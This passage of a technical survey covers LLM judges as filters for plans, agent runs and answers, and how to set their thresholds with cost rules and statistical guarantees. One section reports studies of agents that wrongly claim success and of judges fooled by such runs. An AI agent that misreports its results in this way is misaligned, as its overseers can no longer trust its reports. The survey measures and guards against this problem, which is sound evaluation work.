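A newer model can be very accurate on plans of this kind. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked two models for a single verdict on each plan from PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-4o had a T of 68% and an F of about 3%, and GPT-5 a T of 99.7% and an F of about 0.5%.

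Each model also translated the plan into a formal description for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can reach a given state. This made the results worse. GPT-5's translations were unusable for 7% of the plans, and T was 93% on the rest. If the unusable cases count as rejections, T falls to about 87%. The checker is exact, but it tests only the description it receives, and some of GPT-5's descriptions passed the check without fully matching the original plan.

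Results are less encouraging for agents that plan while acting. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluated agents in simulated environments where a single impossible action ends the attempt. Agents with a critic did no better than a basic agent, and impossible actions ended most of the failed attempts.

The agents and planners in that study also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. Every candidate plan for such a task is bad, so a filter should reject them all. Generating another plan after each rejection gives the judge more chances to accept one by mistake.

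### Plans without a formal description

Plans for using software tools, such as searching for a flight and then booking it, rarely come with a list of exact preconditions. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 720 outputs from planning models. The T and F below follow from the precision, recall and agreement they report.

| Judge | Saw a reference plan | T | F |
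|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 87% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 97% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | yes | 92% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 90% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 90% | 31% |

The last row is the most relevant to filtering in practice, because a developer who already has a correct plan rarely needs to judge new ones. Removing the reference plan more than doubled Gemini's false acceptances and more than tripled its false rejections.

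A reference plan can also lead a judge to reject valid plans that differ from it. Sun and colleagues told the judge to assess whether a plan would work, not whether it resembled the reference. Gemini still rejected about 7% of the correct plans that differed from the reference (about 4 of 54), compared with 3% of all correct plans. *ALRM* (2026), a study of robot arms, also gives its judge a reference sequence. It uses a language model instead of exact matching because more than one sequence can be correct. For example, a robot can put objects in a basket in any order.

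For some plans, code can check the strict requirements, so a model needs to judge only quality. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) accepts a travel plan only if it passes nine fixed checks, such as a hotel for every night and visits within opening hours. A language model then scores the conversation that led to the plan.

The label for a plan also depends on whether the judge is supposed to assess the plan's quality or predict its outcome. These can differ because a sensible plan can fail when a website is down, and a careless one can succeed by luck. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore shows its plan judge only the goal, the available tools and the plan, not what happened next. A developer who measures such a judge against eventual success will count some sound verdicts as errors.

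Judging a run after the agent has finished can also be hard. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judges could tell real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly reported success. On one set of customer-service tasks, no combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even when the judge saw the full task specification.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that judges falsely accepted 12% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Stronger agents' failures also tended to be more convincing, much as Zhou and colleagues found for mathematics.

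Judges can falsely reject a success because they can't see the evidence for it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that missed a success because the phone's screen didn't show the changed setting or the deleted item. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could inspect the environment consistently did better than judges that only read the record.

### Judging one step at a time

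Instead of judging a whole plan at once, a filter can judge each step and reject the plan if any step fails. This makes faults easier to locate, but it gives the judge many chances to reject a valid plan. If the judge wrongly rejects each sound step with probability e, independently of the others, a valid plan with n steps passes with probability

T = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps (e = 2%), the filter rejects 18% of valid ten-step plans. To keep that figure below 5%, the judge could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 200.

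The table adds a plan with exactly one bad step, which the judge fails to notice 30% of the time.

| Steps in the plan | Valid plans accepted (T) | Plans with one bad step accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 30% |
| 10 | 82% | 25% |
| 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 50 | 36% | 11% |

As plans get longer, F and T fall by the same proportion, so T/F stays at about 3.3 and the kept plans are no more likely to be good. The filter rejects more plans of both kinds because the judge mistakenly faults more sound steps. Step-by-step judging is more useful against plans with several faults. If a plan has three bad steps, this judge would miss all three less than 3% of the time.

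A judge's errors are rarely independent. If it misapplies one rule, it may reject every step that involves that rule, so its errors are concentrated in a few plans. At the same average error rate per step, it rejects fewer valid plans than it would if its errors were independent, but rerunning it is unlikely to recover the ones it rejects.

Measured error rates per step can be far above 2%. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with a judge on 41 of 50 checks (82%) of whether a step had achieved its purpose. If a judge assessed each step correctly 82% of the time, with independent errors, it would assess all ten steps of a plan correctly only 14% of the time.

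Reviewing good steps can make them worse. Sun and colleagues had six open models review and revise their own work without a list of error types. Whole plans improved for five of the six, by 3 to 7 percentage points, but single next steps got worse for five of the six, by 7 to 11 points.

A likely reason is that only 9–31% of the whole plans were correct before revision, compared with 60–79% of the single steps, so a mistaken revision to a plan was less likely to ruin a correct answer. The quality of the reviewer also mattered, since none of the six models got worse at single steps when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the outside critic.

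### Error amplification and backtracking

A step judge can also guide the generator as it writes, by scoring each unfinished output on how likely it is to end well. The generator then favours continuations with high scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in these scores can build up even if the judge never rejects a good step.

In one example, the generator writes a string of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, and a string is good if it contains no c. The judge recognises every c, but its score is slightly too high whenever the latest letter is an a. If the score is 10% too high, the generator picks a in 52.4% of cases instead of the correct 50%.

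Over 100 letters, the average number of a's is 52.4 instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. Over 10,000 letters, it is about 5,238 instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many. Every string is still good, but they are no longer a fair sample of the good strings. The distortion grows with the size of the scoring error times the square root of the length.

In another example, the judge's scores arrive one step late, so they contain no information about the choice the generator is making now. They don't help a generator that only moves forward, but one that can go back could use a late score to undo a bad choice.

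The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, does this by treating all the possible outputs as a tree. Each unfinished output branches into its possible continuations, and the method wanders through the tree at random. From any point, it can add a step or remove the latest one:

- The weight for adding a particular step is the generator's probability of that step times the judge's score for the longer output.
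- The weight for removing the latest step is the judge's score for the current output.

If the judge scores an unfinished output 10% too high, VGB is more likely to enter that branch, but the weight for backing out of it is also 10% higher. In the long run the two effects cancel. If the scores for finished outputs are exact and the other scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor, VGB produces finished outputs in almost exactly the right proportions, however long they are.

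This takes more computation. The number of moves in a run grows roughly with the square of the output's length. A run may stop at an unfinished output and have to start again, so the total grows with the cube, though a modified version can reduce that to the square.

In experiments with trained judges, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than the forward-only method on the letter task, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model wrote tests for Python functions, VGB produced a more accurate spread of lengths but did about as well as the forward-only method on two other measures. These tasks are much simpler than planning a trip or operating a plant.

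The guarantee also doesn't cover a judge that only accepts or rejects each step. If the judge gives a sound step a score of zero, VGB never takes that step, and backtracking can't recover the plans that need it. If the score is low but not zero, VGB can still take the step. To produce outputs in the right proportions, VGB also needs an exact check of the finished output, which VAL could provide for a formal plan. VGB has to backtrack before an agent carries out the plan, because the agent may not be able to undo its actions.

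## Choosing the threshold

A developer who has scores and labelled candidates still has to decide how strict the filter should be. If they assign a penalty to each type of error, they can calculate the threshold.

### The cost rule

Let c_A be the cost of a false acceptance and c_R the cost of a false rejection, and suppose a candidate has a probability q of being good. If the filter accepts it, the expected cost is (1 − q) × c_A, because the candidate is bad with probability 1 − q. If the filter rejects it, the expected cost is q × c_R. Accepting costs no more than rejecting when (1 − q) × c_A ≤ q × c_R, which rearranges to

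q ≥ c_A / (c_A + c_R)

The right threshold depends only on how harmful a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection. Suppose a bad program that gets through takes four hours to find and remove, while replacing a good program that the filter discarded takes one hour. The filter should then accept a program only if its chance of being good is at least 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two times were swapped, the threshold would be 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when both errors are equally harmful.

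The harm from each kind of error can also differ between plans in the same pool. A developer might want a cut-off of 0.99 for plans that delete data and 0.7 for plans that only read it. The 0.99 cut-off implies that a false acceptance is 99 times as harmful as a false rejection.

The rule treats each candidate separately. But if the developer needs only one working program, rejecting a second one does no harm, so the best threshold also depends on how many attempts the generator gets.

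### When the scores are not calibrated

The cost rule needs a probability, and an uncalibrated score of 0.8 may mean a 60% chance of being good. The developer can repair the scores first, or can skip probabilities and try every threshold on a labelled sample. With T and F as the shares of good and bad candidates accepted, and p as the base rate, the average cost per candidate is

p × (1 − T) × c_R + (1 − p) × F × c_A

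The developer picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss. This works on any scale, including ratings from 1 to 10. The value of p has to be the share of good candidates in the pool where the filter will run. If half of the labelled candidates are good but only 5% of the real pool is, using p = 0.5 gives a threshold that is far too lenient.

Poor calibration doesn't make a judge's decisions worse if the judge ranks candidates correctly and someone tunes its threshold. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves this for the F-measure, a family of metrics that includes F1. The same is true for expected cost, because the rule that minimizes it accepts every candidate above some point in the ranking.

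The labels should come from the developer's own application, as OpenAI recommends in the guide to its classification service (quoted in Levin, 2026, *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*). Levin points out that many applications already store usable answers, such as which team resolved each support ticket. Before using them as labels, the developer should check that they are correct and answer the same question the model will get.

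Another option is to add a safety margin to the threshold. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, trained judges to predict whether a set of worked examples in a prompt would lead a model to the right answer. They prove that if every score is within ε of the true probability, anything that scores at least τ succeeds with probability at least τ − ε. A developer who needs 0.8 and whose scores may be off by 0.1 could therefore set the threshold at 0.9, but this would reject more good candidates. It is also hard to know ε, the largest error on any candidate. The expected calibration error is an average, so individual scores can be much further off.

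### What a threshold keeps

To see what different thresholds do, suppose that 30% of the candidates are good. Suppose also that scores within each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 1 for good candidates and −1 for bad ones.

| Threshold | T | F | Retention | Precision | Chance that a candidate exactly at the threshold is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
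| −1 | 98% | 50% | 64% | 46% | 5% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 36% | 69% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 17% | 90% | 76% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases precision from 69% to 90%, but the filter then loses half of the good candidates instead of 16%.

The cost rule should be compared with the last column. The odds that a candidate with score s is good are (0.3/0.7) × e^(2s). Precision is an average over everything the filter keeps, so it is always higher than the chance that a candidate right at the threshold is good. In this example, precision reaches 80% at a threshold of about 0.42, but a candidate with that score has only a 50% chance of being good. A developer who needs each accepted candidate to have at least an 80% chance has to raise the threshold to 1.12.

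At a threshold of 1.12, the filter accepts 45% of the good candidates with a precision of 92%. If a false acceptance has a weight of 4 and a false rejection a weight of 1, the total loss on 1,000 candidates is 212. The loss changes little near this threshold, to 214 at 1 and 225 at 1.5, but it rises faster at lower thresholds, to 280 at 0.5 and 492 at 0. With these weights, a threshold of 0 is worse than rejecting every candidate, which gives a loss of 300.

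If only 5% of the candidates are good, the same penalties for errors require a threshold of 2.17, and the filter then accepts only 12% of the good candidates. When good candidates are rare and false acceptances are heavily penalized, the filter has to reject most of the good candidates even if the judge is fairly accurate, and only a better judge can reduce that loss.

### Other rules and the costs they imply

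Many developers choose a threshold without deciding how bad each error is. Their choice still implies a ratio of the harm from a false acceptance to the harm from a false rejection, which equals the odds that a candidate exactly at the threshold is good. If those odds are 2 to 1, the threshold implies that one false acceptance is as bad as two false rejections. The table shows several common rules applied to the example in which 30% of candidates are good.

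| Rule | Threshold | T | F | Precision | Implied c_A/c_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best balanced accuracy | 0 | 84% | 16% | 69% | 0.43 |
| Best F1, "good" as the positive class | 0.19 | 79% | 12% | 74% | 0.62 |
| Probability of at least 0.5 | 0.42 | 72% | 8% | 80% | 1 |
| Best F1, "failure" as the positive class | 0.52 | 68% | 6% | 82% | 1.2 |
| F of at most 5% | 0.64 | 64% | 5% | 85% | 1.6 |
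| Keep the top 20% | 0.79 | 58% | 4% | 87% | 2.1 |
| Cost rule, with costs of 4 and 1 | 1.12 | 45% | 2% | 92% | 4 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of T and 1 − F, is highest when the threshold is set at the score that good and bad candidates are equally likely to get. That score doesn't help tell whether a candidate is good, so the probability that it is good remains the base rate, p. The implied ratio is therefore p/(1 − p). If 5% of candidates are good, the ratio is 1/19, so maximising balanced accuracy treats a false rejection as 19 times as bad as a false acceptance.

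The threshold-tuning tool in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, maximizes balanced accuracy by default, but the library's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* advises users to choose a metric that suits their purpose. In the guide's insurance example, the best threshold for the business is about 0.02. If the predicted probabilities are calibrated, this threshold implies that a missed case costs about 49 times as much as a false alarm.

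F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the share of positives that the filter finds. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that with calibrated scores, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a short proof with calculus, but counting also explains the result. If "good" is the positive class, F1 is twice the number of good candidates kept, divided by the number kept plus the number of good candidates in the pool. Keeping one more candidate that has probability q of being good adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if q is greater than half the current F1.

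The cut-off that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. Maximising F1 therefore never treats a false acceptance as worse than a false rejection if "good" is the positive class, and never treats it as less bad if "failure" is. The choice of positive class changes how strict the filter is, even with the same judge and candidates. The difference is greatest when the judge's scores contain no information. Lipton and colleagues show that the best F1 then comes from calling everything positive, which means accepting every candidate if "good" is the positive class and rejecting every candidate if "failure" is.

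A cap on F suits a developer who has to meet an external limit on what share of bad candidates get through, but it doesn't account for the base rate. If the share of good candidates drops from 30% to 5%, the threshold for an F of 5% stays at 0.64, but precision falls from 85% to 40% and the implied cost ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.19.

Keeping a fixed share of candidates suits a team that can review or use only a certain number of them. But that share doesn't depend on how many candidates are good. If 5% of the pool is good and the filter keeps 20%, at least three quarters of the kept candidates must be bad, however accurate the judge is.

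### Tuned cut-offs and the default of 0.50

In October 2026, Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's work. Decision models are fast commercial classifiers that return a probability. People had marked each record as a pass or a failure, with failures including bookings that didn't go through. Each model estimated the probability that a record was a failure. By default, the services flag a record when that probability is 0.50 or above.

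Husain and Saha compared this default with the cut-off that gave each model its best F1, with failures as the positive class. They also set two minimum requirements for an automatic alert: at least 80% of flagged records must be real failures, and the model must catch at least 80% of failures. The second requirement caps F at 20%. Perplexity Decider, Liquid d1-ultra and OpenAI Decisions could meet both requirements with a suitable cut-off. Liquid d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash gained more from tuning than these three but still fell short of the minimums.

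With only 100 records, the measured rates are imprecise. Using the same records to choose the cut-off and to measure its performance would also make the results look too good. Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into five parts, chooses the cut-off on four of them and tests it on the fifth. The process repeats until each part has been used for testing. If no cut-off meets the minimums on the training records, they advise reporting that instead of lowering the minimums.

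### Thresholds for a safety filter

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how much the threshold can matter and how easily a small sample can mislead. The study put Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, in front of a small chatbot to block harmful requests. The candidates were 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. Jev's score is the probability that a request is harmful, so the filter accepts requests with low scores.

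Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared a system with a single cut-off to one with two. The second system blocked requests that scored above the upper cut-off and passed those that scored below the lower one. For requests in between, the chatbot wrote an answer and Jev judged whether it was harmful. The table shows the whole system's behaviour, including the chatbot's own refusals.

| System | Harmful requests answered (F) | Harmless requests refused (1 − T) | Answers reviewed |
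|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| One cut-off at 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Two cut-offs, 0.30 and 0.90 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| One cut-off at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
| Two cut-offs, 0.60 and 0.78 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

The first system with two cut-offs refuses fewer harmless requests than the single cut-off at 0.50, but it also answers more harmful ones. A single cut-off at 0.765 gives the same refusal rate as the first system and answers fewer harmful requests, without any reviews. A fair comparison of two filters therefore needs to hold one error rate fixed, as in the last three rows.

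For the last row, Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both cut-offs and the cut-off for reviewed answers together, in steps of 0.01. This raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless requests, from 0.9351 to 0.9512. The best single cut-off reached 0.9485. But they chose and scored these cut-offs on the same 970 requests. Three cut-offs in such small steps give hundreds of thousands of combinations, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

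The more complex system did no better in their one test on separate data. They used 60% of the requests to choose cut-offs that refused at most 10% of the harmless ones, then tested those cut-offs on the other 40%. Both systems answered 2.8% of the harmful requests and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones, exceeding the 10% limit. The test included only about 100 harmless requests, so the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 9% to 22%, and chance could explain the excess.

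Testing only on blatantly bad candidates can also make the threshold seem hardly to matter. Of the harmful requests, 520 came from AdvBench, whose requests are blatant and had an average score of 0.98. The other 200 came from XSTest, where the average was 0.87. The filter answered almost none of the AdvBench requests over a wide range of thresholds. On XSTest, raising the single threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 increased the share answered from 7.5% to 14.5%.

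### A new generator needs a new threshold

A stronger generator's mistakes can be more convincing, so more of them may pass a threshold that worked for a weaker one. Iyengar tested this on competition mathematics problems with 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers than of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers, about the number expected by chance.

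This is because the stronger model's answers scored higher in general, whether right or wrong. In the example with normal distributions, suppose a new generator's scores are all 0.5 higher. At the old threshold of 1, T rises from 50% to 69% and F from 2% to 7%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 restores both original rates.

Re-tuning the threshold can't help when the judge is worse at telling the new generator's good candidates from bad ones, as Fiedler's judges were with one generator's biology answers. It also can't help when the filter uses fixed software tests, because there is no threshold to adjust. Iyengar found that the original tests in HumanEval passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

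A stronger generator also produces more good candidates, which lowers the best threshold. If the new generator's scores are 0.5 higher and 60% of its candidates are good, the best threshold is 0.99 with the two types of error weighted 4 and 1, compared with 1.12 for the old generator. The two effects nearly cancel in this example, but they won't always. The developer needs labels from the new generator to know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

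### Two thresholds with referral between them

With two thresholds, a filter can accept high scores, reject low ones and refer the rest to a person or a stronger check. If a referral costs c_H and always gives the right answer, it is cheaper than accepting when c_H is less than (1 − q) × c_A, and cheaper than rejecting when c_H is less than q × c_R. The filter should therefore

- accept if q ≥ 1 − c_H/c_A
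- reject if q ≤ c_H/c_R
- refer everything in between.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces the theory behind such rules to Chow's 1970 work. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, c_H should also include the expected cost of those mistakes.

Suppose again that a false acceptance carries a penalty of 4 and a false rejection a penalty of 1. If a referral carries a penalty of 0.5, the filter accepts at 0.875 and above, rejects at 0.5 and below, and refers 16% of the candidates in the normal-distribution example. The total penalty for 1,000 candidates falls from 212 to 188. If the referral penalty is 0.1, the cut-offs move to 0.975 and 0.1, the filter refers 51% of the candidates, and the total falls to 67. A referral penalty of 0.8 or more never reduces the total, because the expected penalty of the filter's own decision is at most 0.8.

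### Choosing the thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer may want to promise that at most a certain share of the filter's decisions will be wrong. Thresholds that just meet this limit on a labelled sample may not meet it on new data, because the sample's error rate may be low by chance. Risk control methods leave a margin for this.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use such a method for judges of factual answers. The judge first decides from its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and decides again, and if it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The system has one limit on uncertainty for each stage, and the developer chooses both limits together:

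1. Set the highest acceptable share of wrong verdicts, α, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. For example, α could be 10% and δ 5%.
2. Label a random sample of candidates, called the calibration set.
3. Run the judge on each candidate with and without the web search, and record its verdicts and their uncertainty.
4. For a given pair of limits, count how many candidates would get a verdict and how many of those verdicts would be wrong.
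5. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with those counts.
6. Discard every pair whose bound is above α. From the rest, choose the pair that gives the most verdicts.

If a pair gives 200 verdicts and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper bound for δ = 5% is 8.3%, so the pair passes a limit of 10%. With 16 wrong verdicts, the observed rate is 8% but the bound is about 12%, so the pair fails. Strict limits need many labels even if the judge makes no mistakes. It takes 59 verdicts without an error to show that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

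This study's measure of uncertainty is highest when the judge's probability is 0.5, and it is the same at 0.1 and 0.9. A single limit on uncertainty therefore sets two thresholds on the probability, equally far from 0.5. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, thresholds at unequal distances from 0.5 would usually be better.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from MAPIE, a Python library for this kind of method, sets the two thresholds separately. It uses simulated judge scores that give the probability that an answer contains made-up information. The thresholds must ensure, with 90% confidence, that at least 85% of accepted answers are free of made-up information, that at least 80% of rejected answers contain it, and that the judge leaves at most 20% of answers undecided. The method accepts answers that score up to 0.40, rejects those that score 0.50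 or more, and leaves 8% undecided.

A simpler method chose thresholds that just met the targets on the labelled sample. It set both thresholds to 0.40, so it accepted or rejected every item. On new data, 80.6% of its rejections were correct, barely above the target, compared with 87.3% for the method with the guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

The method from Badshah and colleagues sets a single limit on both kinds of wrong verdict combined. Suppose a judge rejects 900 candidates and accepts 100, and 10% of its verdicts are wrong. All 100 mistakes could be acceptances, in which case everything the filter kept would be bad. A developer who cares about the quality of the kept set should count only acceptances in steps 4 and 5, or set separate limits as in the MAPIE example.

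Strictly, the guarantee also holds only for a pair of limits fixed in advance. Searching through many pairs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore offer a more cautious version that uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the number of error-free verdicts needed to show an error rate below 5% rises from 59 to 149.

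When choosing a single threshold, Kotte avoids this penalty by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first one that fails. This procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. The strictest threshold must leave enough labelled candidates to test, and Kotte requires at least 20.

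In experiments by Badshah and colleagues, the share of wrong verdicts, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of generator, judge and question set. These averages don't show how often a single split exceeded the limit.

The guarantee assumes that new candidates come from the same source as the calibration set, so a change of task, generator or judge requires new labels. Search results also change over time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later, more than half of the pages returned were different, but the error rates stayed below the limits.

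Moving to a different dataset caused much worse failures in tests by Kotte, who used language models for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The models' average error rate was already above the limit, and thresholds calibrated on one dataset failed to keep errors within the limit on another in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that kept receiving correct labels from the new dataset certified none of the 16.

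### How much is left undecided

Under a strict limit, a model can leave nearly all cases undecided. The table shows the share of cases that Qwen3-14B left undecided in the experiments by Badshah and colleagues, after it searched the web where necessary. Each question set had 1,000 labelled examples for calibration.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B's answers, 5% limit | Qwen3-8B's answers, 10% limit | Qwen3-8B's answers, 20% limit | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, 10% limit |
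|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79% | 22% | 0% | 54% |
| PopQA | 81% | 11% | 0% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 98% | 74% | 14% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 100% | 95% | 19% | 95% |

Kotte gives (μ − α)/(1 − α) as the minimum share of cases that any method must leave undecided, where μ is the average error rate and α is the limit. The same formula applies to filtering. If 70% of a pool is bad and at most 10% of the kept candidates may be bad, even a perfect judge has to set aside two thirds of the pool. The judge in the normal-distribution example has to set aside 83% to reach about the same precision.

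Qwen3-14B left far more cases undecided than this minimum. With web search, it judged 77% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions correctly, so it needed to leave only about 14% undecided to keep errors to 10% of its verdicts, but it left 95%. Most of the difference probably arose because the judge's uncertainty poorly predicted which verdicts were wrong. When Badshah and colleagues trained a model to estimate the uncertainty from the judge's internal activations, the judge gave verdicts on 44% of HotpotQA cases in one setting, up from 4%.

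Several judges can also give a better estimate of uncertainty than one. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines their votes before setting the threshold. Its judges compare two responses, as in most earlier work on guarantees for LLM judges, according to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026).

More labels help too, because the upper bound moves closer to the observed error rate. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to HotpotQA with a limit of 20%, it gave a verdict on 55% of cases after calibration on 200 labelled examples and 74% after 1,000.

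The web search made a larger difference. With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-14B could decide only 14% of the Natural Questions cases without it, but 81% with it. On PopQA, the share rose from 15% to 100%. Sending uncertain cases to a stronger automatic check first can therefore leave far fewer for people to review.

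## Choosing one answer from many candidates

A user who asks for a proof or a bug fix usually wants one answer, but the system can generate many candidates, filter them and return one that passed. If the filter rejects a good candidate, a later attempt may produce another, but if it accepts a bad one, the user may receive it.

### The chance of returning a good answer

Suppose the generator makes N independent attempts at a problem, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. As before, p is the share of candidates that are good, and the filter accepts a share T of the good ones and F of the bad ones. For a single attempt, let

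a = Tp, the chance that the candidate is good and the filter accepts it

s = Tp + F(1 − p), the chance that the filter accepts it, good or bad (the retention A of the first section, for one problem)

The filter rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Each accepted candidate is good with probability a/s, the filter's precision. The chance of returning a good answer is therefore

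S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar proves this formula and a version for several generators. The formula counts the case where no candidate passes as a failure. The table applies it to a problem that the generator solves on 30% of attempts.

| Filter | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Lenient (T = 0.8, F = 0.1) | 24% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
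| Strict (T = 0.5, F = 0.02) | 15% | 47% | 86% | 91% |

With one attempt, a filter can only lower the success rate, because it sometimes rejects the only good answer. As the number of attempts N grows, the success rate rises toward a limit of a/s. The lenient filter does better for up to nine attempts, and the strict one does better from ten onwards.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of T to F. If a developer halves both, the ceiling stays the same, but getting close to it takes about twice as many attempts. More attempts can therefore make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances.

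This only works if the filter accepts at least some of the good candidates for the problem. Yin and colleagues found that checkers written by models sometimes reject every correct solution, and extra attempts are then useless. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues had been unsure whether this would ever happen in practice.

### Problems of different difficulty

The formula describes one problem, so to forecast results for a whole set, a developer has to apply it to each problem and average the results. Applying it to the average p instead makes the forecast too optimistic. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solved competition mathematics problems on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

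*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much an unreliable judge hurts when choosing one answer from many. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and about 21% of the answers were right. The experiment simulated an unreliable judge by flipping some of a perfect judge's verdicts.

| How the system chose among 32 answers | Correct |
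|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 77% |
| Judge with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53% |
| Majority vote, no judge | 46% |
| Judge with 30% of verdicts flipped | 29% |
| Judge with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21% |

Flipping 10% of verdicts makes T 0.9 and F 0.1. If p were 0.21 on every problem, the formula would give 70%. The measured 53% is lower because many problems have a p well below 0.21, and on those the judge accepts far more bad answers than good ones at the same F. A majority vote, which needs no judge, did better than a judge that was right on 70% of its verdicts.

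Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from using a second generator. Iyengar calculated that mixing Llama 3 8B with Gemma 7B would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it added only 1.6.

### When the filter rejects everything

If the filter rejects every candidate, the system can return nothing or fall back on some answer. Returning one of the rejected candidates at random adds (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ × p(1 − T) to the chance of success.

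| Filter | If all fail | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | return nothing | 24% | 60% | 77% |
| Lenient | return a random reject | 30% | 62% | 77% |
| Strict | return nothing | 15% | 47% | 86% |
| Strict | return a random reject | 30% | 56% | 87% |

The fallback matters most when the filter is strict and there are few attempts. It removes the loss at N = 1, because the system now returns its only candidate even if the filter rejects it. It also reduces the harm from strictness, so the strict filter performs as well as the lenient one at eight attempts.

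These extra successes come with many extra wrong answers. In the example, a rejected candidate has a 9% chance of being good under the lenient filter and 18% under the strict one. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a candidate is worth returning only if its chance of being good is above 50%, so this system should return nothing rather than a rejected candidate.

Papers differ in how they handle a filter that rejects every candidate, which makes their results hard to compare. Iyengar counts an empty result as wrong, as do Dorner and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues give it the generator's unfiltered success rate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a batch procedure that returns any one of the candidates. The same filter looks worst when an empty result counts as wrong.

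If the judge scores the candidates and rejects them all, choosing one at random is rarely the best fallback. *VERDICT* (2026), which checks reasoning about images and text one step at a time, found that choosing the highest-scoring reject beat choosing one at random. Questions that needed the fallback were harder than average.

Another option is to keep the most common answer. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each mathematics problem four times. If all four answers agreed, the system returned that answer without calling a judge. Otherwise, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the different answers using an itemised form. It had to quote the facts each solution relied on, list the conditions its method required, and then give a verdict. If no solution passed, the system kept the majority answer.

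| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
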